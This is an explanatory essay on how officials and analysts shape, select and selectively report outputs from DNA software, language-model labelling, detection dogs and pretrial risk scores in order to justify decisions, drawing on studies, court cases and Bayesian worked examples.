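# How people steer, pick and report machine outputs to justify decisions they have already made

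## How a person can shape what a machine appears to say

Police officers, judges, caseworkers and other officials often justify a decision by pointing to a machine output, meaning the score, match, alert or text that a system produces before anyone acts on it. Examples include face recognition matches and risk scores, which are numbers or categories estimating how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. A detection dog's alert is included here, although a dog is not a machine, because police and courts use it much as they would an instrument reading and it raises the same difficulties. Each case involves an operator, the person who runs the system, reads its output or passes it on.

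A machine's output persuades people because it seems independent of the operator's opinion. It may be much less independent than it looks, since the operator may have picked the system, supplied the inputs, run it several times, or decided whether anyone else would hear the result. People who rely on such outputs mostly assume faithful relay, meaning that the operator passes on the output complete and unaltered, whether or not it suits the operator. Operators depart from this in several ways, some dishonest and many not, and the paperwork can look identical in all of them.

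### From the choice of system to the written record

Forensic DNA analysis is a useful example because researchers have documented nearly every step at which people can shape the result. Suppose a swab carries traces from three or four people. A program calculates how probable the measured pattern would be if the suspect were one of them and how probable it would be if a stranger were there instead, then reports the ratio of the two. The 2026 article *When algorithms testify* notes that an analyst oversees the important decisions and the expert determines how to present the result in court.

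The choice of program can change the result. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examines a US federal case in which analysts ran two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, on the same item. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that the person had not contributed. TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million for the same hypothesis, depending on the reference population. Thompson traced the gap to modelling parameters, thresholds for what counts as a signal, estimates of the mixture's proportions and an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele applies at some points in the genome. Nothing here suggests that anyone steered the result, but an operator who knew both programs could pick the one more likely to give a convenient figure.

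Courts have responded to such differences in more than one way. A 2016 review of forensic science by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) described a murder case in which the same two programs led to different conclusions about whether the defendant's DNA could be in the mixture. The judge excluded the DNA evidence. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a Superior Court of New Jersey judge denied a defence motion to exclude STRmix results.

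A person can also shape the result by choosing the inputs. Examiners who interpreted DNA mixtures without such software had to choose which genetic markers to include in the calculation, and those choices could change the answer enormously. In a double-homicide case from 2003, a Virginia prosecutor told the jury that the chance of a coincidental match on a discarded glove was 1 in 1.1 billion. The defendant was sentenced to death. A later paper argued that the chance was about 1 in 2, and PCAST considered its case reasonable. Shifts of this size can also happen without any motive. When Texas laboratories changed how they handled missing markers, the statistic in one case went from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36.

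Operators have even more room to adjust settings and rerun the system when it is a language model, because each rewording of the request acts as a new setting. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A researcher who picked a reasonable model and prompt in good faith had about a 31% risk of reaching a wrong conclusion with the best models, and about half with small ones. A researcher who wanted a particular wrong conclusion could instead search for a reasonable configuration that produced it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one configuration produced a false positive. Better models erred less, but even high accuracy did not eliminate the risk. Deliberate selection is virtually undetectable afterwards, because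 the chosen configuration looks as defensible as any other.

Interpreting the output is a separate step, and context can influence it. PCAST describes a Georgia rape case in which two DNA experts knew that one suspect had implicated another in a plea bargain, and that prosecutors could use this testimony only if DNA evidence corroborated it. Both concluded that they could not exclude the second suspect. Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian later gave the same data, without the story, to 17 examiners. One agreed with the original experts and 12 excluded the suspect. The plea bargain may not account for the whole difference, because examiners vary even when given the same context. In another experiment, 19 experts received identical profiles and an identical mock case, and their answers ranged from exclusion to a match with odds of 1 in 209 million. Still, agreement from only one of 17 examiners is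 hard to explain by this variation alone.

According to the 2025 article *First impressions matter*, some older statistical methods could give biased figures if the analyst settled on one interpretation of a pattern before calculating how rare the pattern was.

After reading the output, the operator may follow it or override it by making a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The last step is the record, which is the only step a reader of the file sees. The operator can leave out an output, leave out the fact that anyone used a system, or edit an entry once events have shown what would be useful.

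### Cueing, reporting and following

Cueing means influencing an output, knowingly or not, so that it matches what the operator already believes. The term comes from dog handling. *Cueing*, a lexicon entry from the US standards institute NIST, covers anything anyone says or does, consciously or not, and any stimulus in the surroundings, that makes a dog respond to a place whether or not the scent is there. A cued dog may well be right, but its response no longer depends much on the scent. In one experiment, handlers who expected hidden drugs or explosives reported alerts in rooms that held neither. A leading prompt can cue a language model in the same way.

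In selective reporting, the operator controls what the audience learns about the outputs without changing them. The operator passes on outputs that support a decision and omits the rest, or hides that a system was involved.

VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* describes research on two further terms for how people respond to an output once they have it. Automation bias is following machine advice despite good evidence that it is wrong. Selective adherence is following it more readily when it matches one's prior beliefs. In a single case, an observer can distinguish the two only when the advice contradicts what the official already believes, because an official with automation bias then follows the advice and a selective adherent does not.

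### Agency laundering

None of those terms captures the use of a machine to avoid answering for a choice. The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this agency laundering: escaping responsibility for one's own decision by attributing it to a machine or process. The comparison is with criminals who mix illicit cash into the takings of an honest business. Behind it stands a view of responsibility on which a responsible person is someone from whom others may properly demand reasons. An agent launders when five conditions hold together:

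1. The agent is morally responsible for some domain.
2. The agent ensures that something else (a process, a person, an entity) has a causal part in what happens there.
3. The agent ascribes to it, openly or by implication, morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In this way the agent obscures the extent of their own causal role.
5. As a result, the agent fails to account adequately for events they are responsible for.

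These conditions come from an invented example that involves no technology. A department chair wants to abolish a subfield and has the authority to do so, but she wants to avoid angering its specialists. She appoints a committee of people she knows are hostile to the subfield, and when the specialists complain, she replies that the committee decided. In a variant, she still wants to abolish the subfield and knows that any full committee would vote to do so, but she delegates because she believes in democratic governance. The first four conditions plausibly hold in both versions, but the fifth fails in the variant because she only has to explain why she set up the committee, and she can do that honestly.

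Abolishing the subfield may be justified in either story. Laundering a decision wrongs the people who are owed reasons for it, even if the decision is a good one. The minutes of the two committees might read the same, so to tell them apart an outsider would have to look at how the chair chose the members.

Rubel and colleagues apply the test to Houston's school district, which dismissed teachers based on proprietary scores that the teachers could not audit. The district defended the scores as reliable measures of student progress, which is different from an individual teacher's contribution to that progress. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering. They reach the opposite conclusion about the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, who received a sentence in the maximum range after the COMPAS risk tool rated him high risk. The judge cited the score but also gave reasons based on Loomis's conduct,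 and the state supreme court held that independent factors must support any use of such scores.

That acquittal seems generous. A duty to write down independent reasons does not show which reasons led to the decision, and a judge who cites scores only when they support his decision can comply every time. Rubel and colleagues allow that the judge may have been "confabulating", giving his own reasons for a conclusion that the score had produced. The concealment would then be reversed, with the judge's reasons hiding the machine's influence.

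Deliberate cover requires the operator to know that the output did not drive the decision and to present it as though it had. A handler who leans towards a suspicious car without noticing lacks this knowledge, and so does an examiner who has heard about the plea bargain. Even laundering can happen without this knowledge. *The Algorithm Decides* (Johnston, 2023) describes officials who simplify an opaque system to help the person affected and end up attributing the decision to it. This still deprives the person of a way to contest the outcome.

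An official may also reject an output because they honestly disagree with it. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials to find out whether they ignored algorithmic tools, deferred to them or combined them with their own judgment. An official who combines the two follows some outputs and overrides others, which looks just like selective adherence to an outside observer. The best signs of honesty are that the unwelcome output stays in the file and that the official's objection to it would apply equally to outputs they liked.

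### What a shaped alert is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much damage the shaping does. It is how much more probable an output is when the suspicion is true than when it is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains, it connects to belief through the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}$$

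H is the suspicion and E is the output. The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds, and odds of *x* correspond to a probability of *x*/(1 + *x*).

If an officer's suspicions that cars contain drugs are right 20% of the time, the prior odds are 0.25. If a system alerts for 90% of cars with drugs and 10% of cars without them, the likelihood ratio is 9. An alert therefore raises the odds to 2.25, which is a probability of about 69%.

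If the officer's suspicion influences the reading and raises detection to 95% and false alerts to 60%, the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.6 and the posterior probability to about 28%. The higher detection rate might look good in training records, but an alert now adds very little to the suspicion that helped produce it.

A person can also run the system five times without cueing it and report an alert if any run produces one. If the errors are independent, this gives an alert for almost every car with drugs (1 − 0.1⁵) and for 41% of clean cars (1 − 0.9⁵). The probability that a car with a reported alert has drugs is then about 38%.

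| How the alert came about | Alert if true | Alert if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no cueing | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| One run, cued by suspicion | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% |
| Any alert in five runs | 99.999% | 41% | 2.4 | 38% |

A reader who sees only "the system alerted" will assume the top row applies. If the officer in the bottom row got one alert and four silences, the five results together have a likelihood ratio of about 0.0014, which lowers the probability of drugs to roughly 0.03%. By reporting only the alert, the officer can still make a search appear justified.

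That row depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against making without justification. Rerunning a program that always returns the same answer to the same input changes nothing, so its ratio stays at 9. Real cases probably fall between these two extremes. Changing the settings between runs makes the errors less alike, which is why shopping among configurations has more effect than rerunning the same one.

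If officers keep only the outputs that agree with their suspicions, the agreement in their files is no evidence that the instrument is accurate. Suppose two officers each suspect 100 cars of carrying drugs, and 20 of each officer's suspicions are correct. One checks the cars with a system that alerts on 90% of cars with drugs and 10% of cars without. The other flips a coin and counts heads as an alert. Each files the alerts and discards the other results, so both files show perfect agreement between officer and instrument. That agreement was certain with either instrument, so its likelihood ratio is one and it cannot help anyone tell the system from the coin. The coin even produces more alerts, about 50 compared with about 26. To learn anything about accuracy, an outsider needs the discarded outputs or an independent check of what the cars contained. Checking only the filed alerts would show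 how often an alert was right, but not how many cars with drugs the system missed.

### Evidence that the decision came first

An operator who has already made a decision would have acted the same way whatever the system returned. Having a belief beforehand proves little, since everyone in the example above starts with a suspicion.

The most direct evidence in a single case is an order, message or draft that records the decision and is dated before the system's first logged run. A draft may have been provisional, so it is stronger evidence if the operator had already begun to carry it out. The log can also be evidence if it shows that the operator stopped at the first agreeable output, or changed settings only after unwelcome ones. A technical fault could explain one or two reruns, but is unlikely to explain a string of reruns that always ends at the same answer. Evidence that the operator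 chose the system because they knew what it would return also suggests that the decision came first.

Comparing cases comes closest to testing the definition, because it shows whether the operator decided the same way when the output supported the opposite decision or when there was no output. But this comparison requires the outputs that selective reporting removes.

Operators can create better evidence in advance. Krane, in *Interpretation errors in DNA profiling*, recommends that analysts write down their conclusions about a crime sample before they look at the reference samples. Baumann and colleagues similarly want researchers to register their model settings beforehand and report every combination they tried. A dated note of this kind lets an outsider compare the operator's views before and after the output. If a contrary output didn't change the operator's view, the operator may have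 had good reasons to distrust the machine, and the file should contain them. If the file instead cites a later, more favorable output as the reason for the decision, it is hard to maintain that the operator honestly disagreed with the first one.

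## Detection dogs that alert where their handlers expect

In the early twentieth century, many people in Germany believed that a horse named Clever Hans could count. When someone asked him an arithmetic question, he tapped a hoof and usually stopped at the right number. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans and found that he failed when nobody present knew the answer or when he could not see the questioner. Hans was responding to small changes in posture and expression that people made unintentionally as his taps reached the correct number. Pfungst found these movements hard to suppress even after he had discovered them.

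Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) note in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* that the onlookers in the story were also willing to interpret what they saw to fit their expectations. Both problems can arise when a police officer walks a dog around a car.

A detection dog learns to signal certain odours with an alert, such as sitting, lying down, barking or scratching. It may also learn to alert to something its handler does. According to the IAABC Foundation Journal's *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection*, many trainers teach a dog to lie down by moving food towards the ground, so a dog that alerts by lying down may be responding to its handler's movements. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) lists other handler cues that Papet noticed while training and testing teams: changing pace, staring at a likely hiding place,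 tapping surfaces, tightening the leash and reaching for the reward too soon.

### Eighteen teams in a church

Lit and colleagues recruited 18 handlers and their dogs from law enforcement agencies. Every team was certified to detect drugs, explosives or both. The researchers tested them in a church because it was unlikely ever to have contained either, according to UC Davis Health (2011).

The researchers told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper in two of the rooms marked where a scent was. None of the rooms contained a target scent. One room had neither paper nor decoys, one had only the paper, one had only decoys (sausages and tennis balls hidden to tempt the dogs), and one had the paper placed where a decoy was hidden.

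Every team searched every room twice, for five minutes at a time, for a total of 144 searches. An observer who did not know how the researchers had prepared the room recorded the location of each alert the handler called. Handlers called 225 alerts, all of them wrong. Erowid's *False Alerts* reports that 21 searches ended without an alert and 123 produced at least one. Ensminger and Papet add that one team appears to have made no false alerts. If so, that team accounts for eight of the 21 searches without an alert, and the other 17 teams completed only 13 of their 136 searches without one.

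In the rooms with paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and fewer searches were clean than in the rooms without it. The sausages and tennis balls drew fewer alerts than the paper did. Lit and colleagues concluded that human influence affected where the alerts occurred more than the dogs' own interest did.

The paper changed where handlers reported alerts, but the average number of alerts did not differ noticeably between the four conditions. This is a narrower result than most summaries suggest. UC Davis Health, for example, wrote that teams gave false alerts "particularly when the handler believed that there was scent present". But every handler had reason to believe this in every room, because the researchers had told them to expect up to three scents in each. The experiment included no room that the handlers thought was empty, so it cannot show how many of the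 225 alerts came from their expectations.

### Cued dogs and misreported alerts

The handlers decided what counted as an alert, and nobody filmed the searches, so the observers' notes would look the same in three different cases. A dog may have sat down at the paper because its handler slowed down and stared there. A dog may have sniffed the paper and moved on, while a handler who expected an alert thought they saw one. Or a handler may have called an alert knowing that the dog had not given it. Only the first of these is cueing. Lit and colleagues acknowledged that handlers may have called alerts that the dogs' behaviour did not justify.

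Outright invention seems the least likely of the three, since the handlers had no suspect and no search to justify. They did have some reason to report alerts, because they thought the scents were there and a blank result would have looked like a failure. The incentive can be stronger on the road. Ensminger and Papet cite a federal case, *United States v. Escobar*, in which a suspect agreed to a search after hearing that a dog had alerted to her luggage, though no dog had sniffed it. The court barred prosecutors from using the evidence.

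Whichever of these happened, the alert depends less on what is in the car, so the distinction matters little to the driver whose car the police search. It does affect how easily the problem can be detected. Video would show that an alert never took place, but it might not show a slight change in the handler's breathing or grip on the leash. Lit, who used to handle detection dogs, wanted someone to repeat the experiment with cameras.

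There is some video evidence that handlers cue their dogs. Ensminger and Papet describe a 2010 experiment in which dogs took a scent from car-bomb fragments and followed trails to the person who had handled the fragments. Two dogs alerted to decoys, and the researchers concluded from the recordings that the handlers had cued the dogs. The handlers were not supposed to do this and knew the cameras were on.

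### Objections and later tests

Ensminger and Papet's main complaint about the church experiment is contamination. At the start of each testing day, an experimenter carried triple-bagged samples of marijuana and gunpowder into each room and briefly set the containers down by the door, so that the handlers would believe someone was hiding scents. Lit and colleagues replied that no dog alerted near the doors where the containers had stood, and that detection dogs learn to find the source of a scent rather than scattered traces. Ensminger and Papet dispute the point about training, since dogs commonly learn to follow scattered traces to their source. A room that had never held the samples would have settled the matter, but the experiment did not include one.

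Contamination could have inflated the total of 225 alerts, but it is a much less convincing explanation for why they clustered at the paper, unless the traces happened to collect there.

Ensminger and Papet also doubt that the experiment resembles an ordinary traffic stop. They think it is closer to a case where surveillance officers have told the handler that there are drugs in the car, which creates a stronger expectation than merely finding a driver suspicious. They would let courts consider the experiment when weighing an alert, but they reject the idea that it makes dog evidence junk science.

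In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) wrote that nobody had yet followed up the church experiment. They tested 20 professional teams and 39 teams that do scent detection as a sport. Each team searched three areas. The first two each contained one real target, and the last contained none. The researchers told half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty, and told the rest only that they would search three areas.

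Knowing the number of targets had no detectable effect on false alerts in the empty area. However, sport handlers who did not know the number spent 69 seconds longer there than those who did, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. The professional teams showed no significant difference in time spent or in how often the dogs looked back.

This is not a failed replication, because the instructions may not have changed anyone's expectations. When DeChant and colleagues asked the handlers afterwards whether they had expected a target in the last area, the two groups gave similar answers. Half the professional teams had also missed the target in the first area, and about a third had missed the one in the second. A handler who knew that there were two targets and had found only one still had reason to expect another. With ten professional teams in each group, even a fairly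 large effect could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also never told anyone where a target was, and in the church it was a belief about location that shifted the alerts.

In the empty area, 40% of professional handlers and 51% of sport handlers called at least one false alert. Eight sport handlers had found both targets and knew that there were only two, yet two of the eight still called an alert in the empty area. Those two had no reason to expect a third target, so expectation can't explain every false alert. DeChant and colleagues raise the possibility that a dog alerts in the hope of a reward after searching for a while without success. Among the sport teams, false alerts came about 20 seconds later in a search than correct ones.

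The researchers then found similar accuracy in single-blind searches, in which the judge knew where the target was, and double-blind ones, in which the judge faced a wall. The handlers did not know the location in either case, so this tested whether the judge gave it away, and the judge was a researcher who knew about unintentional cues. The 2018 study *You Are Not My Handler!* also has limited relevance, because it did not vary what the handlers believed. It did show that the handler affects the dog's performance: nine dogs detected targets better with one handler than with another, and three would not work for the second handler at all.

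The evidence supports an effect of handlers' expectations on where teams alert, although it comes mainly from one experiment with 18 teams. It is still unclear whether suspicion makes a team alert more often, which matters more to a driver whose car is the only place the dog will sniff.

### What officers find after an alert

The largest set of field records on drug dog alerts in *Probable Cause on a Leash* (Phipps, 2014) comes from a 2006 review by the Ombudsman of New South Wales, an independent Australian watchdog. Over two years, 17 police dogs gave 10,211 alerts, mostly to young adults in public places such as stations and dance parties. Officers found drugs in searches after 2,664 of those alerts, or 26%.

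The success rates of individual dogs ranged from 7% to 56%, although all were Labradors with the same training. The lowest and highest rates are based on relatively few alerts, 57 for the worst dog and 180 for the best. Each dog generally worked with a single handler, so a low rate could be due to either a poor dog or a handler who influenced it.

The remaining 74% is the share of alerts after which officers found nothing. Phipps calls this a false positive rate, which is misleading, because a false positive rate is the share of people without drugs to whom the dogs alerted. Calculating that requires knowing how many people the dogs passed without alerting. Even without any influence from its handler, an accurate dog will often be wrong if few people carry drugs. In Phipps's example, a dog alerts to 95% of cars with drugs and 6% of cars without. If 2% of cars contain drugs, only 24% of its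 alerts are correct.

A roadblock described in the 1995 case *Merrett v. Moore* fits this explanation. Dogs sniffed about 1,450 cars and alerted to 28, and police arrested one person for possessing drugs that the dogs had learned to detect. That is a very poor success rate, but the dogs gave no alert at 98% of the cars, whereas the teams in the church gave at least one alert in 85% of their searches. The settings are too different for a fair comparison, but we would expect this difference if handlers call fewer alerts when they have no particular suspicion.

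Police also attribute low success rates to residual odour. A dog may correctly smell a drug that was there earlier, or one that has rubbed off on someone's clothes. In New South Wales, close to 60% of the people on whom officers found nothing admitted using or handling cannabis, or being near people smoking it. If all those alerts count as correct, the success rate rises from 26% to about 70%.

This is a serious reply, but the admissions are hard to interpret without knowing how many people the dogs passed by at the same dance parties would have said the same thing. The New South Wales police themselves told the Ombudsman that they knew of no scientific evidence that dogs alert to people who have merely been near cannabis smokers. Officers also search a car to find what is in it now, so an alert to the smell of last week's drugs may be accurate and still be a poor reason to search.

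Residual odour can also explain away any alert. In *Arizona v. Wright*, a 2009 case that Ensminger and Papet discuss, the dog alerted nearly every time its handler used it, and the state attributed this to residual odour. The trial judge replied that if almost every car smelled of drugs, it was hard to see how the dog was useful. The dog had also given a false alert during certification, when residual odour should not have been a factor. The judge suspected cueing and suppressed the evidence, and the appeal court agreed.

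### How US courts treat an alert

Police in the United States can search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause, which means a fair probability of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Dogs are legally useful because police don't need probable cause for the sniff itself. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that walking a drug dog around a lawfully stopped car is not a search under the Fourth Amendment. The officer in that case had not suspected drugs beforehand. The Court reasoned that a sniff reveals only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. Justice Souter dissented, calling the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction".

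That reasoning has weakened since. Phipps notes that dogs trained on cocaine respond to methyl benzoate, a by-product that is also used in perfumes. In one school search, dogs alerted to two students, but the search turned up only a bottle of perfume. Legal cannabis creates a larger problem. In *Ford v. State* (Edwards, 2025), a Florida appeals court held that police can no longer rely on an alert alone if the dog cannot distinguish illegal marijuana from medical marijuana or hemp. But in December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit still treated an alert as presumptively sufficient, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *United States v. Saine* (2026).

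*Florida v. Harris* (2013) set the current test for a dog's reliability. A dog named Aldo alerted at the door handle of Clayton Harris's truck, and the officer found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo had learned to detect. About two months later, the same officer stopped Harris again. Aldo alerted at the same handle, but the officer found nothing illegal. He suggested that Harris had probably left the smell of methamphetamine on the handle.

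The officer kept records only of alerts that led to arrests, so nobody could work out how often his dog, Aldo, had been wrong. The Florida Supreme Court found this decisive and required the state to produce field records. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that a court may presume a dog's alert provides probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog in a controlled setting, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested it. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption by challenging the dog, the test or the particular alert.

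The Court had a fair reason for preferring tests to field records. In a test, somebody knows whether there is a scent to find, but when a roadside search finds nothing, the dog may have been wrong or the drugs may have been well hidden. However, a test removes the officer's suspicion of a particular driver, which is what makes cueing likely at a traffic stop. A dog could score perfectly when its handler doesn't know where to look and still follow the handler's hunch at the roadside.

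DeChant and colleagues report that the handler or the evaluator commonly knows whether a target is present in a test. In a 2010 Oregon case that Ensminger and Papet describe, however, the handlers did not know where the drugs were, and the people who hid them wore gloves and walked around other parts of the area so that the dogs could not follow their trail. In a Kansas case from the same year, a defence expert complained that the dog's records did not show when the handler had known the target's location. Ensminger and Papet want every programme to include areas with nothing to find, since a handler who knows that every test contains a target has a reason to keep going until the dog alerts.

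National standards exist, but handlers often don't know them. Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from the field*, surveyed US handlers of explosives dogs, 62 of whom completed the questionnaire. Certification was compulsory for 92%, yet only 14% said their dog held a certificate under the current national standard for explosives detection. Handlers who volunteer for such a survey may well be more interested in standards than their colleagues.

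Defendants who argue that a handler cued the dog usually lose. In an Iowa case from 2010, the handler walked backwards in front of the dog, tapped the car and repeated the word "Drugs!" The court reasoned that he could have cued the dog to the right spot only if he had known that drugs were there. Ensminger and Papet reject this reasoning, and the church experiment supports them, since a mistaken belief about a location was enough to attract alerts to it. But in 2008 a federal judge in Nebraska suppressed the evidence after watching a video and agreeing with an expert that the handler had raised his hand immediately before the dog sat.

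Recent decisions have mostly favoured the police. In *State of Idaho v. Joshua J. Barritt* (Brody, 2026), the Idaho Supreme Court upheld a search by a deputy whose dog, Payk, had alerted to seven vehicles in 15 days. The deputy found drugs or related evidence in three of them, or 43%. One of the three was Barritt's car, so without it the record was two out of six. Payk had passed certification with a perfect score, which the court considered a better measure than the field record.

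The deputy testified that he did not regard an alert as bad just because he found no drugs, and he had an explanation for each of the four empty searches. In one vehicle he had smelled marijuana himself, which is good evidence that the dog was right. In another, the driver said that a brother who used the car smoked marijuana. A third driver had air fresheners in the car and a history of marijuana use, and a records search showed that the occupants of the fourth vehicle had a long drug history. These two histories are much weaker evidence. They would support the dog only if such histories were rarer among the drivers to whom it did not alert, and in those 15 days there were only two sniffs without an alert to compare. The deputy may well be right about Payk, but he would count almost no alert as a mistake.

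Several courts have also accepted alerts that only the handler could recognise, although in 2000 a federal judge in Nebraska required an "objectively observable" indication from the dog. The Court of Appeals of Virginia (2025) held that a handler's credible testimony about changes in a dog's untrained behaviour can support probable cause even without a formal alert. The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld a search at a Texas checkpoint where the handler had recognised an alert in his dog's repeated straining to get under a bumper. Judge Huskey of the Idaho Court of Appeals also affirmed a conviction in a case that depended on an officer's account of how the dog behaved before alerting.

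There is some scientific support for treating a dog's interest in a spot as evidence even when the dog does not alert. When teams in the DeChant experiment missed a target, the professional dogs had still sniffed at it for about 9.5 seconds longer than at a comparable spot nearby. But relying on interest lets a handler's expectations influence the result more, because a judge can check on video whether a dog sat down but has to take the handler's word for what a particular kind of sniffing means.

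Defendants can challenge a claimed alert only if they can see how the dog has behaved elsewhere. Shawna Pendleton's lawyer had collected videos of a dog named Edo that allegedly showed him sniffing car doors briefly and then "seeking confirmation" from his handler, according to *Idaho Supreme Court rules the state must give drug dog records to defendant* (Boise State Public Radio, 2023). Prosecutors called further videos and documents unimportant and too burdensome to collect. The Idaho Supreme Court unanimously ordered them to hand the records over. In *State of Idaho v. Shawna Rae Pendleton* (Bevan, 2026), it reversed an order suppressing the drugs from her car, but on the separate question of whether Edo had made the sniff a search by touching the car with his nose.

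## Judges who cite risk scores when they help and set them aside when they do not

Software or a court officer produces a risk score before the judge sees it. Esthappan (2024) notes in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* that some officers adjust the inputs until the score fits their own view. The judge then decides whether to follow the score and whether to mention it when explaining the decision. A judge who cites scores only when they support the decision can make a personal preference look like the result of a calculation.

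Most of the evidence comes from pretrial decisions in the United States. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant, who is still presumed innocent, can go home to wait for trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, demand money bail, or order detention. Bail can amount to detention, because some defendants can't pay it.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

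Dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scientists built with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. Its inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, such as previous convictions and missed court dates. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that the PSA rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Officials calculate the scores the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction uses its own framework to turn them into a recommendation, based on how much risk it will accept.

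Kentucky used a simpler checklist, which Albright (2025) describes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A court officer answered yes-or-no questions about the defendant's record, current charge and circumstances, and added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge and could share the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

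In June 2011, a new state law made bail without money the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. These defendants accounted for 90% of cases, but judges had been granting such bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a default matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4, whereas the law's default covered scores below 14. The default therefore reflected the legislature's wish for more releases as well as a prediction of risk. A judge could agree that a defendant posed a moderate risk and still think such defendants should have to pay for bail.

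### Kentucky's missing releases

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky's release rates with what they would have been if judges had followed every recommendation. The rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen from 63% to 100%. It rose to 67% instead, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge released 37% of these defendants without money bail, but some judges did so for more than 70% and others almost never did.

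Judges had to give a reason for overriding the default, but a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. It also cited a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the outlet that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. That looks like selective adherence, but the moderate band is wide, so a fair comparison needs defendants with the same number of points.

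Albright found that the recommendations had a large effect on bail decisions, even though releases rose only slightly. Officers were already calculating risk levels before June 2011 and could tell judges about them. The new law kept the same calculation but added a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants and none for high-risk ones. This let Albright test two theories about why recommendations change decisions. The prediction theory is that a recommendation gives the judge information about the defendant. The liability theory is that it makes a visible mistake less harmful to the judge, because a judge who followed the state's advice can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

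The liability theory rests on a simple model in which judges care about damage to their reputations. A judge demands money bail when

$$\frac{c_d}{c_m} < \frac{P(m)}{P(d)}$$

Here *P(m)* is the probability that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released without money bail, and *P(d)* is the probability that money bail will keep the defendant in jail. The harm to the judge is *c<sub>m</sub>* if a defendant released without money bail misses court or is arrested again, and *c<sub>d</sub>* if the defendant stays in jail. Nobody can check whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court and avoided arrest, so it is hard to tell when a judge has been too harsh.

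Suppose half of defendants given money bail stay in jail, and a visible mistake is ten times as bad for the judge as a detention. The judge will set money bail for anyone whose risk exceeds 5%. If a recommendation makes a visible mistake half as bad for the judge, the cut-off rises to 10%, even though the judge has learned nothing new about any defendant.

Under the prediction theory, the law should have changed nothing, because judges already had the risk levels. Under the liability theory, bail should have become more lenient for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk defendants. Albright compared the two groups in about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given bail without money rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a baseline of 31%.

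The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of them may have been hearing the levels for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been using them, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Before the law, the change in label affected judges' decisions about 80% as much as it did afterwards, which suggests that they had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the share of defendants receiving lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points near the line between moderate and high risk. Of those just above the line, 16% received lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of 30–40%.

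Albright also checked defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

These results are strong evidence against the prediction theory as a full explanation, but weaker evidence for liability in particular. A judge who felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes would also have granted more lenient bail without learning anything about the defendant. Albright mentions New York judges who routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, but they could have been deflecting blame or giving their true reasons. Albright also cites an immigration study by Hausman in which releases fell by half after software stopped recommending them. That study can't settle the question either, because the predictions changed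 at the same time.

Albright's 15 points are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's four because Albright counted bail decisions that required no money, while Stevenson and Doleac counted people who got out of jail. Some defendants who no longer had to pay would probably have paid and been released anyway.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders out of prison or jail. The score covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended prison or jail. A low score added a recommendation to divert the offender to probation, a community sanction or, for some of those recommended for prison, a shorter stay in jail. The share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted changed little, from 34% to 33%.

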